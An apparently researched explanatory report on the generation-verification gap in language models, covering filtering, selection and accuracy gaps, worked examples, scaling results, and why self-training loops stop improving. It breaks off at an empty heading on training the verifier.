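# The generation-verification gap and how far language models can improve themselves

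## What is the generation-verification gap?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities it learned in training. Because the choice is partly random, a model asked the same question ten times can give several different answers, some right and some wrong. The same model can also judge a finished answer. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for several related measures of these two abilities. Some compare how well a model recognises correct answers with how well it produces them, and others measure how much its ability to recognise correct answers can improve the answers it produces. These abilities matter for training because a model that can pick out its own better answers might learn from them without a person marking them.

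The intuition behind the generation-verification gap comes from tasks in which checking an answer is easier than producing one. Filling in a sudoku takes many trials, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly by looking for repeated digits. Wei gives this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* and also lists tasks that lack the asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The asymmetry also depends on what information the checker has. Checking a competition maths problem is trivial with an answer key. A verifier that is always right, usually because it has the key, is called an oracle verifier. The harder cases are those for which nobody has a key in advance.

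None of this guarantees that a language model is better at checking answers than at producing them, because a short checking procedure helps only a model that can carry it out reliably.

### The self-improvement loop

Most methods by which a model trains on its own judgement share three steps, as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point out:

1. The model answers each question many times. In this role it is the generator.
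2. The same model, under a different prompt, scores each answer. In this role it is the verifier. It may write a short justification followed by a score from 1 to 10, or the researchers may read off how probable it finds the word "Correct" as against "Incorrect".
3. The researchers train the model further on the answers that scored well, so that it comes to produce such answers without the verifier's help.

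The simplest version of the third step is rejection sampling, which trains the model only on the answers the verifier accepts. The loop is closed if every training signal comes from the model itself. Many systems don't have a closed loop because they use a stronger model as the verifier or add a reward model, which is a model trained (often on human ratings) to score answers numerically for quality. Song and colleagues explain that a closed loop is appealing because human ratings are expensive and provide little information in areas where models outperform people, and because a model at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

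### The filtering gap

Song and colleagues define the gap between a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

The generator f assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. J(f) is the average quality of its answers over all the questions in a task. When answers are either right or wrong, J(f) is Pass@1, the share of questions that a single sample answers correctly. The verifier gives each answer a score, u_g, as a stand-in for its true quality, which the loop cannot observe. The function w turns that score into a weight of zero or more. The reweighted distribution f[w(u_g)] is the result of multiplying each answer's probability under f by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities for each question add up to one.

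In rejection sampling, w is 1 for scores at or above a threshold and 0 below it, so f[w(u_g)] is the generator's answers with the low-scoring ones removed. Another scheme, from reinforcement learning, uses w(s) = exp(s/β), which keeps every answer but gives it a weight that grows exponentially with its score s. A smaller constant β favors high-scoring answers more strongly.

The gap is accuracy after filtering minus accuracy before, and larger is better. Setting g equal to f gives the self-improvement case. Researchers also use the same name for at least two other quantities. To keep the meanings apart, this report uses the labels "filtering gap" (for this one), "selection gap" and "accuracy gap", which are not standard terms.

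*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) defines a forerunner of the filtering gap called the "generator-discriminator gap." A positive gap means that a model can detect when its own outputs are poor, so a discriminator (another name for a verifier) could improve them.

A positive filtering gap does not yet make a better model, because no training has happened. Song and colleagues give three conditions for a full round of the loop to work. The generator's answers must vary in quality; a model that always gives its single most probable answer leaves the verifier nothing to choose between. The verification must be informative. If, on every question, the weights correlate positively with true quality, the filtering gap is sure to be positive. And the retraining must be faithful, meaning that the new model's accuracy lies within some small error ε of the accuracy of the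 filtered answers. From this last condition a lower bound follows directly:

J(new model) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε

If filtering raises accuracy by 24 points and retraining loses at most 5 of those points, the new model is at least 19 points more accurate than the old one. This bound covers only one round, because retraining changes both the generator and the verifier, so the next round has a new gap.

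The new model can also score higher than the filtered answers it learned from, and Song and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution. Some benchmarks accept answers only in a set format, so a model that learns the format in retraining scores higher even if its underlying answers are the same. They therefore measure the filtering gap itself instead of comparing accuracy before and after training. To exclude other effects of training, they also used base models, which have been pretrained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions.

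### A worked example, and the relative gap

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, 400 are right and 600 are wrong. The verifier accepts 320 of the right ones and 180 of the wrong ones, so 320 of the 500 accepted answers are right, or 64%. The filtering gap is 64% minus 40%, or 24 percentage points.

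The ratio between the verifier's acceptance rates, 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, determines how much filtering helps. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by 80/30, from 400 to 600 before filtering to 320 to 180 after. A verifier that accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones would reject 500 answers without changing the odds.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the proportion of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy. On a single question, this equals the filtering gap. Over a whole dataset, the two can differ slightly, because pooling accepted answers across questions gives more weight to easy questions, which have more accepted answers.

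They also tested whether the number predicts actual improvement. Using twelve models, they paired every solver with every verifier and let the solver try each problem until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times, keeping the last attempt if the verifier accepted none. The actual improvement tracked the predicted one much more closely with ten attempts than with three, because more attempts bring accuracy closer to the predicted level. In the worked example, accuracy under this procedure reaches 58% with three attempts and almost the full 64% with ten.

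A model's accuracy limits how large its filtering gap can be. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each question, they divide the improvement from filtering by the largest improvement possible, then average these ratios over all questions. In the example, filtering gained 24 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is 40%.

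If the verifier stays the same but the model's starting accuracy rises to 90%, then 900 of 1,000 samples are right and 100 are wrong. The verifier accepts 720 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 96%. The filtering gap shrinks to 6 percentage points, but the relative gap rises to 60% because accuracy could improve by at most 10 points.

This is a general pattern. Write p for the starting accuracy on a question, and a and b for the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Accuracy after filtering is the share of samples that are right and accepted, over the share that are accepted at all, a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, also derives:

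pa / (pa + (1−p)b)

Subtracting p and tidying up gives the filtering gap:

p(1−p)(a−b) / (pa + (1−p)b)

Dividing by the room for improvement, 1−p, gives the relative gap:

p(a−b) / (pa + (1−p)b)

This last expression rises with p whenever a > b > 0. In the example, both it and the filtering gap change with the model's accuracy, even though the verifier's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same. The expression climbs from near zero, when the model is almost always wrong, towards 62.5%, when it is almost always right. The filtering gap rises to a peak of about 24 points at a starting accuracy near 38%, then falls.

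A relative gap that grows from one model to the next is therefore weak evidence on its own that the later models are better judges, because some of the growth may come from their being right more often. The formula holds a and b fixed, but in practice they may change. If a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, b rises, which reduces the relative gap. Separating the two effects requires knowing the acceptance rates themselves.

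### The selection gap

Someone who asks a model a question usually wants one answer rather than a filtered set, but the system can still draw many samples and return the one its verifier ranks highest. For this setting, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap differently. Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K samples is correct, and the success rate is the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. The selection gap is Pass@K minus the success rate. It is never negative, because a verifier can pick a correct answer only if one was sampled, and it is zero for an oracle verifier.

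The direction of merit has flipped. A large filtering gap is good news and a large selection gap is bad news, which is confusing when both go by the same name. The two fit together, however:

Pass@K − Pass@1 = (success rate − Pass@1) + (Pass@K − success rate)

The left side is the most that drawing K samples could gain over drawing one. On the right, the first bracket is the gain achieved and the second is the selection gap. For example, suppose that out of 100 questions, the model gets 60 right on the first try, the verifier picks a correct answer on 75, and at least one sample is correct on 90. The possible gain is then 30 points, of which 15 are achieved and the other 15 are the selection gap. Iyengar writes the same 75% success rate as the chance that a correct candidate exists (90%) times the chance that the verifier picks a correct one when it does (about 83%).

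Unlike the filtering gap, the selection gap depends on how many samples the system draws. In the earlier example with 40% starting accuracy, suppose the system returns a random accepted answer and fails if there are none. With two samples, Pass@2 is 64% and the success rate is 48%, a selection gap of 16 points. With ten samples and the same verifier, Pass@10 is above 99% but the success rate is just under 64%, so the gap is about 35 points. As the number of samples grows, the improvement over the starting accuracy approaches the filtering gap of 24 points, and the rest of the improvement in Pass@K becomes the selection gap. A rule that picks the highest-scoring answer can end up above or below that limit, depending, as Iyengar shows, on how often the very highest scores go to correct answers.

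Two selection gaps are comparable only at the same K, the number of samples drawn per question. A wide gap can mean that the verifier is poor, or that the system drew so many samples that nearly every question has one that is correct by chance.

### The accuracy gap

In the third sense, the gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on two kinds of question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, ask a model "What is the capital of France?" and, separately, "Is Paris the capital of France?". The accuracy gap is how much better it does on the second kind of question than on the first. Their verification score, which measures accuracy on the second kind, is the average of how often the model accepts true statements and how often it rejects false ones. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from 2013, it was right half the time, but it accepted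 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%.

The difference of 34 points somewhat overstates the contrast, because blind guessing is right 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions but almost never on an exact final score. Davidson and colleagues therefore also report verification scores after subtracting the score of the best constant answer. The choice of false statements also affects the verification score, since "London" is a harder wrong answer to reject than "Banana".

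This use of the term extends beyond facts. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models of increasing strength answer 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult exam, and then judge each other's answers. As the models got stronger, their accuracy at judging rose faster than their accuracy at answering. But when most answers are wrong, a judge can score well by rejecting nearly all of them, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it can find the good ones.

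Other papers use the vocabulary even more broadly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) say a problem has a generation-verification gap when a good verifier is simpler than a good generator, and so easier to learn from data. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) uses uncertainty instead of accuracy, comparing how unsure a model is of its ordinary responses with how unsure it is of the ones it selects as best.

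The table below applies the measures to the verifier from the worked example, which accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The accuracy gap is the share of the model's own answers that it judges correctly, minus the share it gets right.

| Measure | Model right 40% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering gap | 24 points | 6 points |
| Relative filtering gap | 40% | 60% |
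| Selection gap, ten samples | 35 points | 4 points |
| Accuracy gap | 34 points | −11 points |

In the bottom right cell, the model gets 90% of its answers right but judges only 79% of them correctly, which makes it a worse judge than solver. Surprisingly, filtering still removes most of its errors. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gap as the premise that a model verifies strictly better than it generates, and questions self-refinement's reliance on this premise because it often fails. Filtering, at least, requires only that the verifier accept right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

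## Which models and tasks show a gap, and does it grow with scale?

Song and colleagues measured the filtering gap in base models from seven families: Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The main tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer, using one of four methods:

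- In multiple choice, the model writes no reasoning, and an answer's score is how probable it finds "Correct" as against "Incorrect".
- In the reasoned yes/no method, the model writes a short justification and then a verdict.
- In the reasoned score method, it writes a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10.
- In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winner of each pair advances. Five rounds leave one answer out of 32.

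### The scaling trend

Under some of these methods, most clearly the reasoned score, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, the total amount of calculation used to pretrain the model. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap, and that this amount differs between model families. The ordinary filtering gap showed no such trend. The table gives their GSM8K results for two families when the filter kept answers with a reasoned score of 8 or more.

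| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Filtering gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
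| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Song and colleagues call the growth monotonic, meaning that it never reverses, but in Qwen-1.5 the relative gap dipped between 4B and 7B. The dip was larger when the filter required a score of 9, with the gap falling from 8.1% to −0.4%. With multiple choice, the relative gap showed no trend in this family. When the filter kept the top fifth of answers to each question, the gap was 16% at 7B, −16% at 14B, −7% at 32B and 19% at 72B.

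The paper also concludes that small models cannot improve themselves, and says that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had zero or negative gaps under nearly all methods. Its figures support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of eight settings, reaching 4.6 points with multiple choice, and Llama-2 7B's gap was never negative. For both models the reasoned methods gained less than a point, so these models may struggle more with writing a useful justification than with telling right answers from wrong ones.

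The trend is also less reliable in models further trained to hold conversations or follow instructions. It was absent in Qwen-1.5-Chat on GSM8K and in Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. It appeared in Llama-2-Chat, but that family has only three models. Song and colleagues expected noisier results from these models, partly because some newer ones had already been through a round of self-improvement before release.

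### Are larger models better judges?

The relative gap rises with a model's accuracy even if its judgement stays the same, so the table does not show whether larger models judge better. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers 22% more often than wrong ones (for example, 61% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones), whatever the model's size. At the accuracies of the four Qwen-2 models, this verifier would produce relative gaps of roughly 5%, 10%, 14% and 15%. The measured gaps were 1.6%, 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3%. Rising accuracy alone is therefore enough to explain the trend from 1.5B upwards.

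Qwen-1.5 looks similar. A verifier with a constant 13% advantage would produce a relative gap within one percentage point of the measured one for every model from 1.8B to 32B. Only the 72B model clearly exceeds this prediction, with a relative gap of 15% instead of about 9%.

The advantage could stay constant even if models become better at verification as they grow. A larger model may be a better judge, but it also makes subtler mistakes, so the two effects could cancel out when it judges its own answers. To separate them, Song and colleagues paired generators and verifiers of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families.

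With the generator fixed, larger verifiers produced larger filtering gaps. This is much better evidence than the scaling trend because accuracy before filtering is the same in each comparison, so the increase must come from better judgement. With the verifier fixed, larger generators produced smaller gaps, partly because a model that is usually right leaves few errors to remove. But the Llama-2 models' accuracy on GSM8K ranges only from 12% to 48%, and over that range the gap would widen if the verifier judged every model's answers equally well. The narrowing therefore suggests that the larger models' errors were harder to spot. Small verifiers did not always produce a positive gap when they judged larger generators.

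In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance rates directly. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

Verifiers were more likely to accept correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but the share of wrong answers they rejected followed no clear pattern with difficulty. Their written reasoning suggests this happened because they often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a verifier that got a hard problem wrong would reject a correct answer to it. Verifiers made this kind of mistake in 39% of wrongful rejections on hard problems.

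The generator's strength mainly affected how verifiers treated wrong answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer, it would accept them only 3.1 times as often as wrong ones for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 times as often for Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong ones would miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which made their errors harder for a verifier to notice.

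Verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers, but less so on hard problems. On problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose almost linearly with solving accuracy. On hard maths problems, verification accuracy levelled off around 65%, where guessing would score 50%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it barely improved.

Filtering with GPT-4o as the verifier helped weak-to-medium generators most, as they make detectable errors but still produce enough right answers to keep. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 afterwards. Replacing a 7B verifier with GPT-4o made little difference for the strongest generators, as neither verifier improved their results much.

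### Models trained to reason

The models in Song and colleagues' study predate the spread of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models, including the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning families, on nine benchmarks. More accurate models did not gain more from checking their own answers, and the two reasoning families gained almost nothing.

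This conflicts less with the earlier trend than it seems to. Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain, which, like the ordinary filtering gap, isn't adjusted for how much room a model has left to improve. Song and colleagues found no trend in the ordinary filtering gap either. But in the newer results, models that were better at solving problems also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, which is a direct sign of worse self-judgement.

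Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. These counts don't show that the checks worked, and comparing models before and after training gives better evidence. In both Qwen families, post-training for reasoning made models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-checking, but it also made them more useful as judges of other families' answers. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

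Models that get better at solving problems do not automatically get better at checking their own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports this pattern in training too. Models trained only to generate answers did not become correspondingly better at judging them, but models trained only to judge their own solutions solved problems about as well as those trained to generate answers.

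The newest models are good but imperfect judges of mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then asked 29 models to grade the same steps. Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right steps it accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. GPT-5 reached 87%. Llama-3.3-70B reached 54%, and its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. The newer gpt-oss-20B reached 75% with less than a third of Llama's parameters, so larger models are not always better judges.

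Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, repeated the test with whole proofs and newer models. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models did, but accepted flawed ones 13 percentage points more often on average. When they accepted a flawed proof, they either repeated its faulty reasoning or filled in a missing argument without saying so.

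The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's score by as much as 27 points because it led the model to reject correct proofs. Combining several specialised prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B close to frontier level. A low score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot judge proofs.

### Sudoku and trivia

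Song and colleagues tested filtering on 288 4×4 Sudoku puzzles and found that most models gained nothing, even though Sudoku is the standard example of a task that is easier to check than to solve. Filtering almost tripled Qwen-2 72B's accuracy, adding 17 points to its original 8.8%. Llama-3.1 70B went from 1.7% to about 7%, and Qwen-1.5 72B from 2.0% to 3.3%. No other base model gained more than 0.6 points, and Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B lost accuracy despite their size.

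Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included plenty of checked maths and very little checked sudoku, though they offer this only as an explanation after the fact.

They expected trivia to fail for a different reason. If a model never learned who wrote a book, it can't check a proposed author either. They tested this with multiple-choice verification on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In the Qwen-2 family, accuracy rose with model size from 6.5% to 41.5%, but the filtering gap stayed below one point. Across all the families tested, the gap was between −2.3 and 0.8 points.

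Lu and colleagues found a similar division between tasks. Verification helped most on sudoku, logic puzzles and maths problems, and less on science or general knowledge questions. It also helped less on matrix multiplication, which has no obvious shortcut for checking. These differences appeared mostly when models checked other models' answers, since checking their own helped little on any task.

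### Recognising facts before recalling them

Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise facts better than they recall them, despite the near-zero result on trivia. They invented 150 facts that the models could not have seen before, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They then trained models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), at two sizes each, on the paraphrases alone. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to supply the answer, to confirm it, and to reject a false one.

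In all eight models, verification improved before generation, so for a while a model could reliably confirm a cure that it could not yet name. The accuracy gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model kept one to the end. The gap reopened when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off much higher. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to giving the new answer but continued to confirm the old one as well.

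Davidson and colleagues see signs of the same process in commercial models, whose training data they could not control. They compared facts that probably appear online often (stock index closing prices), less often (basketball scores) and rarely (lottery numbers), for events from 2002 to 2024. Models could neither produce nor verify the rarest and oldest facts. With more coverage, they could verify answers before they could produce them, and with enough coverage they could do both. GPT 5.4 was between these extremes on basketball games from 2013, recognising scores far more reliably than it recalled them.

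This accuracy gap shrinks with scale. Averaged over the three kinds of fact, it was 28 points for GPT 5.4, 33 for the smaller GPT 5.4 Mini and 39 for the smallest version, Nano. In Google's Gemini 3 family, it was 18 points for the largest model and 31 for the smallest. Nano's figure should be read with caution, because the model almost never gave a correct answer, often declined to give one, and scored below chance at verification. Longer reasoning did not close the gap in either family's largest model.

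Davidson and colleagues propose that filtering did nothing on Natural Questions because its facts are so well covered that models can generate answers as well as they can verify them. That is hard to reconcile with the models answering fewer than half of the questions correctly. A better explanation might be that the questions are a mixture of facts a model always gets right and facts it never gets right, since filtering helps with neither.

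The two studies also measured different things. If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers about the 2013 games as well as it judged the scores it was shown, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers made the false scores by shifting true ones by up to ten points. A model's own wrong answers are ones to which it already assigns a high probability, so it may well accept them when asked to check them. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N, in which a model generates several answers and keeps the one it rates highest, so a large accuracy gap on facts could coexist with a filtering gap near zero.

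## Why does self-improvement stop after a few rounds?

A positive filtering gap implies improvement for one round only. To see what happens over several rounds, Song and colleagues trained four Qwen-1.5 base models (7B, 14B, 32B and 72B) on their own filtered answers to GSM8K problems, then had each new model generate, judge and train again. The models judged answers with the reasoned yes/no method. The filtering gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. On MATH, the gap took four rounds to fall that far.

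If retraining reproduces the filtered answers faithfully, the total improvement is the sum of the filtering gaps from each round. The first gap was 1.8 to 4.1 points for these models, so a loop that stalls by the third round can add only a few more points.

The 7B and 14B models gained more than their filtering gap in the first round, but the extra gain came from learning the benchmark's answer format. Before training, a looser scoring method counted correct answers that the strict one missed, and after one round the two methods agreed.

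### Wrong answers that keep passing

Filtering alone does not explain why improvement stops so early. In the earlier example, a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy from 40% to 64% in one round. If those acceptance rates held in every round, accuracy would reach 83% after two rounds and 93% after three.

The rates would hold only if the verifier judged each answer afresh. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round the model produces only answers the verifier has already accepted. The verifier accepts them all again, so accuracy stays at 64%.

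Real verifiers seem closer to this second case. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each answer 64 times, and on most answers the larger models gave almost the same verdict every time.

Improvement stalls even sooner with multiple-choice verification, where the 7B model's gap dropped to nearly zero after a single round. This method pushes accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, and filtering can't help with a question whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

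Repeated training also made the models' answers less varied. Pass@K rose over the rounds when K was small but fell when K was large. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard question 2% of the time. The chance that a hundred samples include the right answer is then 87%. If training reinforces a wrong answer and the 2% drops to 0.2%, single-try accuracy on that question barely changes, but the chance of finding the right answer in a hundred samples falls to 18%.

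To find the cause, Song and colleagues retrained the 7B model with verifiers that stayed fixed from round to round. Pass@K did not fall with an oracle verifier, but it fell again with Qwen-1.5 72B, a much stronger model than the one being trained. The 72B model still accepts some wrong answers, and training makes those answers more common at the expense of rare correct ones. Variety therefore shrinks because wrong answers pass the filter, not because of training on self-generated text alone. Song and colleagues suggest that this loss also explains why the gap closes, but the experiment does not test that directly.

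### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) presents a theory of where the gains come from and why they end. Self-training can make information a model already has easier to reach, but it cannot add information the model lacks. A model can easily compute the probability it assigns to any complete response, but finding the most probable response can be intractable, because the model writes piece by piece and the most probable opening may not lead to the most probable response. Self-training does some of this search in advance and stores the result in the model, which Huang and colleagues call "sharpening".

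The base model gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), and its most probable response is y\*(x). A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it gives y\*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to produce such a model is to sample N responses to each prompt from the base model, keep the one with the highest π(y|x), and train on it.

How many samples this takes depends on a coverage coefficient:

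C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y\*(x)|x)

If the most probable response to each prompt has a 1% chance of being sampled, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε². Sampling, selecting and training matches this bound for a fixed δ, up to logarithmic factors, if the new model can represent the selected responses. A form of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C, but it needs further assumptions, including that the top response beats the runner-up by a clear margin.

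In the reinforcement-learning version, the ideal update raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, this means squaring each probability before rescaling. Three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and to 87%, 11% and 2% after two. Over further rounds, accuracy climbs towards 100% if the first response is right, but falls towards zero if the second is. The answers become nearly identical, so the filter has little left to choose between. This matches Song and colleagues' results, where Pass@K rises for small K and falls for large K.

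The theorems guarantee convergence to the most probable response, which may be wrong. They also apply only when the score is the response's probability, whereas most self-training loops score responses with a judging prompt. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones for every model and task they examined. They also trained Phi-3.5-Mini on the most probable of 50 responses to each question and compared it with the original model, which chose the most probable next token at each step. At the best checkpoint of each run, accuracy had risen in relative terms by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. In some other cases, choosing by probability lowered accuracy because it favoured short answers with too little reasoning.

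### A rate equation for the gap

Sharpening describes an endpoint without saying how quickly a model approaches it. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* adds a timetable. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary responses (the negative logarithm of their probability), and U_v its uncertainty about the responses it selects as best. The gap G is U_s − U_v. The theory assumes that both uncertainties fall at rates that depend on the gap:

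dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t counts rounds of training, k and b are constants, and α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier and catches up. Solving the equations gives exponential decay towards a floor:

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α−β)t)

The floor, b/k, can be above zero, so training may stop before the gap closes. In total, the solver's uncertainty falls by α/(α−β) times G₀ − b/k, where G₀ is the starting gap. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the multiple is 1. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the multiple is 2, and it grows without limit as β approaches α. Under these assumptions, the way to keep the solver improving is to keep the verifier improving too.

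The curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty on GSM8K and MATH over ten rounds with Phi-4-mini. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 73% to 89% on GSM8K and from 30% to 45% on MATH. Among the 1-billion-parameter models tested, the one that had already been through reinforcement learning improved most slowly, with an estimated α of 16, compared with 146 for a model with only basic fine-tuning.

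A good fit is stronger evidence for how quickly improvement levels off than for why it does. Many processes that level off look roughly exponential, and the training directly minimises U_v, so we would expect uncertainty to fall whatever causes improvement to stop. Uncertainty also falls when a model becomes more confident in wrong answers.

### Self-made labels against an answer key

Self-improvement may stop because the verifier no longer gives useful labels, or because the model has learned all it can from the questions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who.

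In the basic method, a Gemma 3 model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. Answers with a clear majority of "correct" verdicts became good examples, those with a clear majority of "incorrect" verdicts became bad examples, and the rest were left out. Training then made the good examples more probable relative to the bad ones. For comparison, oracle runs used labels from the answer key.

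The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight. A two-stage curriculum added a second round of training, on puzzles with four or five people. In the revision method, the model used its own feedback to rewrite rejected answers, then trained on pairs of rejected answers and their accepted revisions. The table compares runs with the same number of training rounds.

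| Model and training | Accuracy before | With its own labels | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, two-stage curriculum | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round with revision | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Training on its own labels gave the 4B model about 60% of the gain it got from oracle labels, both after one round and after two. In the comparisons with equal rounds, it fell short of the oracle-trained model by 5.9 and 8.5 points. These comparisons slightly favour self-labelling, because its figures are the best from four settings for the size of majority a label needed. Qi and colleagues report a larger usual shortfall of 8–13 points, but their range compares some one-round runs with a two-stage oracle run.

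With revision, the 12B model came within a point of the oracle result, a gap smaller than the usual variation between runs. Revision did not help the 1B model. Even in the 4B model, one step of revision on 100 answers corrected 27 wrong ones but spoiled 12 right ones, so the method helps only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils.

The clearest evidence that the model's own labels limited further improvement comes from a second round of training on the same puzzles. The 4B model had reached 40.7% accuracy after the first round. A second round with its own labels raised this to 43.3%, and a third reached only 44.1%. When the second round used oracle labels instead, accuracy rose to 53.2%, so the model could still learn much more from these puzzles.

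The model also still had right answers to learn from. Its Pass@32 was 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three self-labelled rounds, far above its single-try accuracy. Self-training made the model more likely to give right answers it could already find, but didn't noticeably widen the range of puzzles it could solve.

The model's judgement improved. Before training, it accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones. After one round, it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The sample of training puzzles is small, but it suggests that better judgement on average is not enough to prevent a slowdown.

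### Training the verifier

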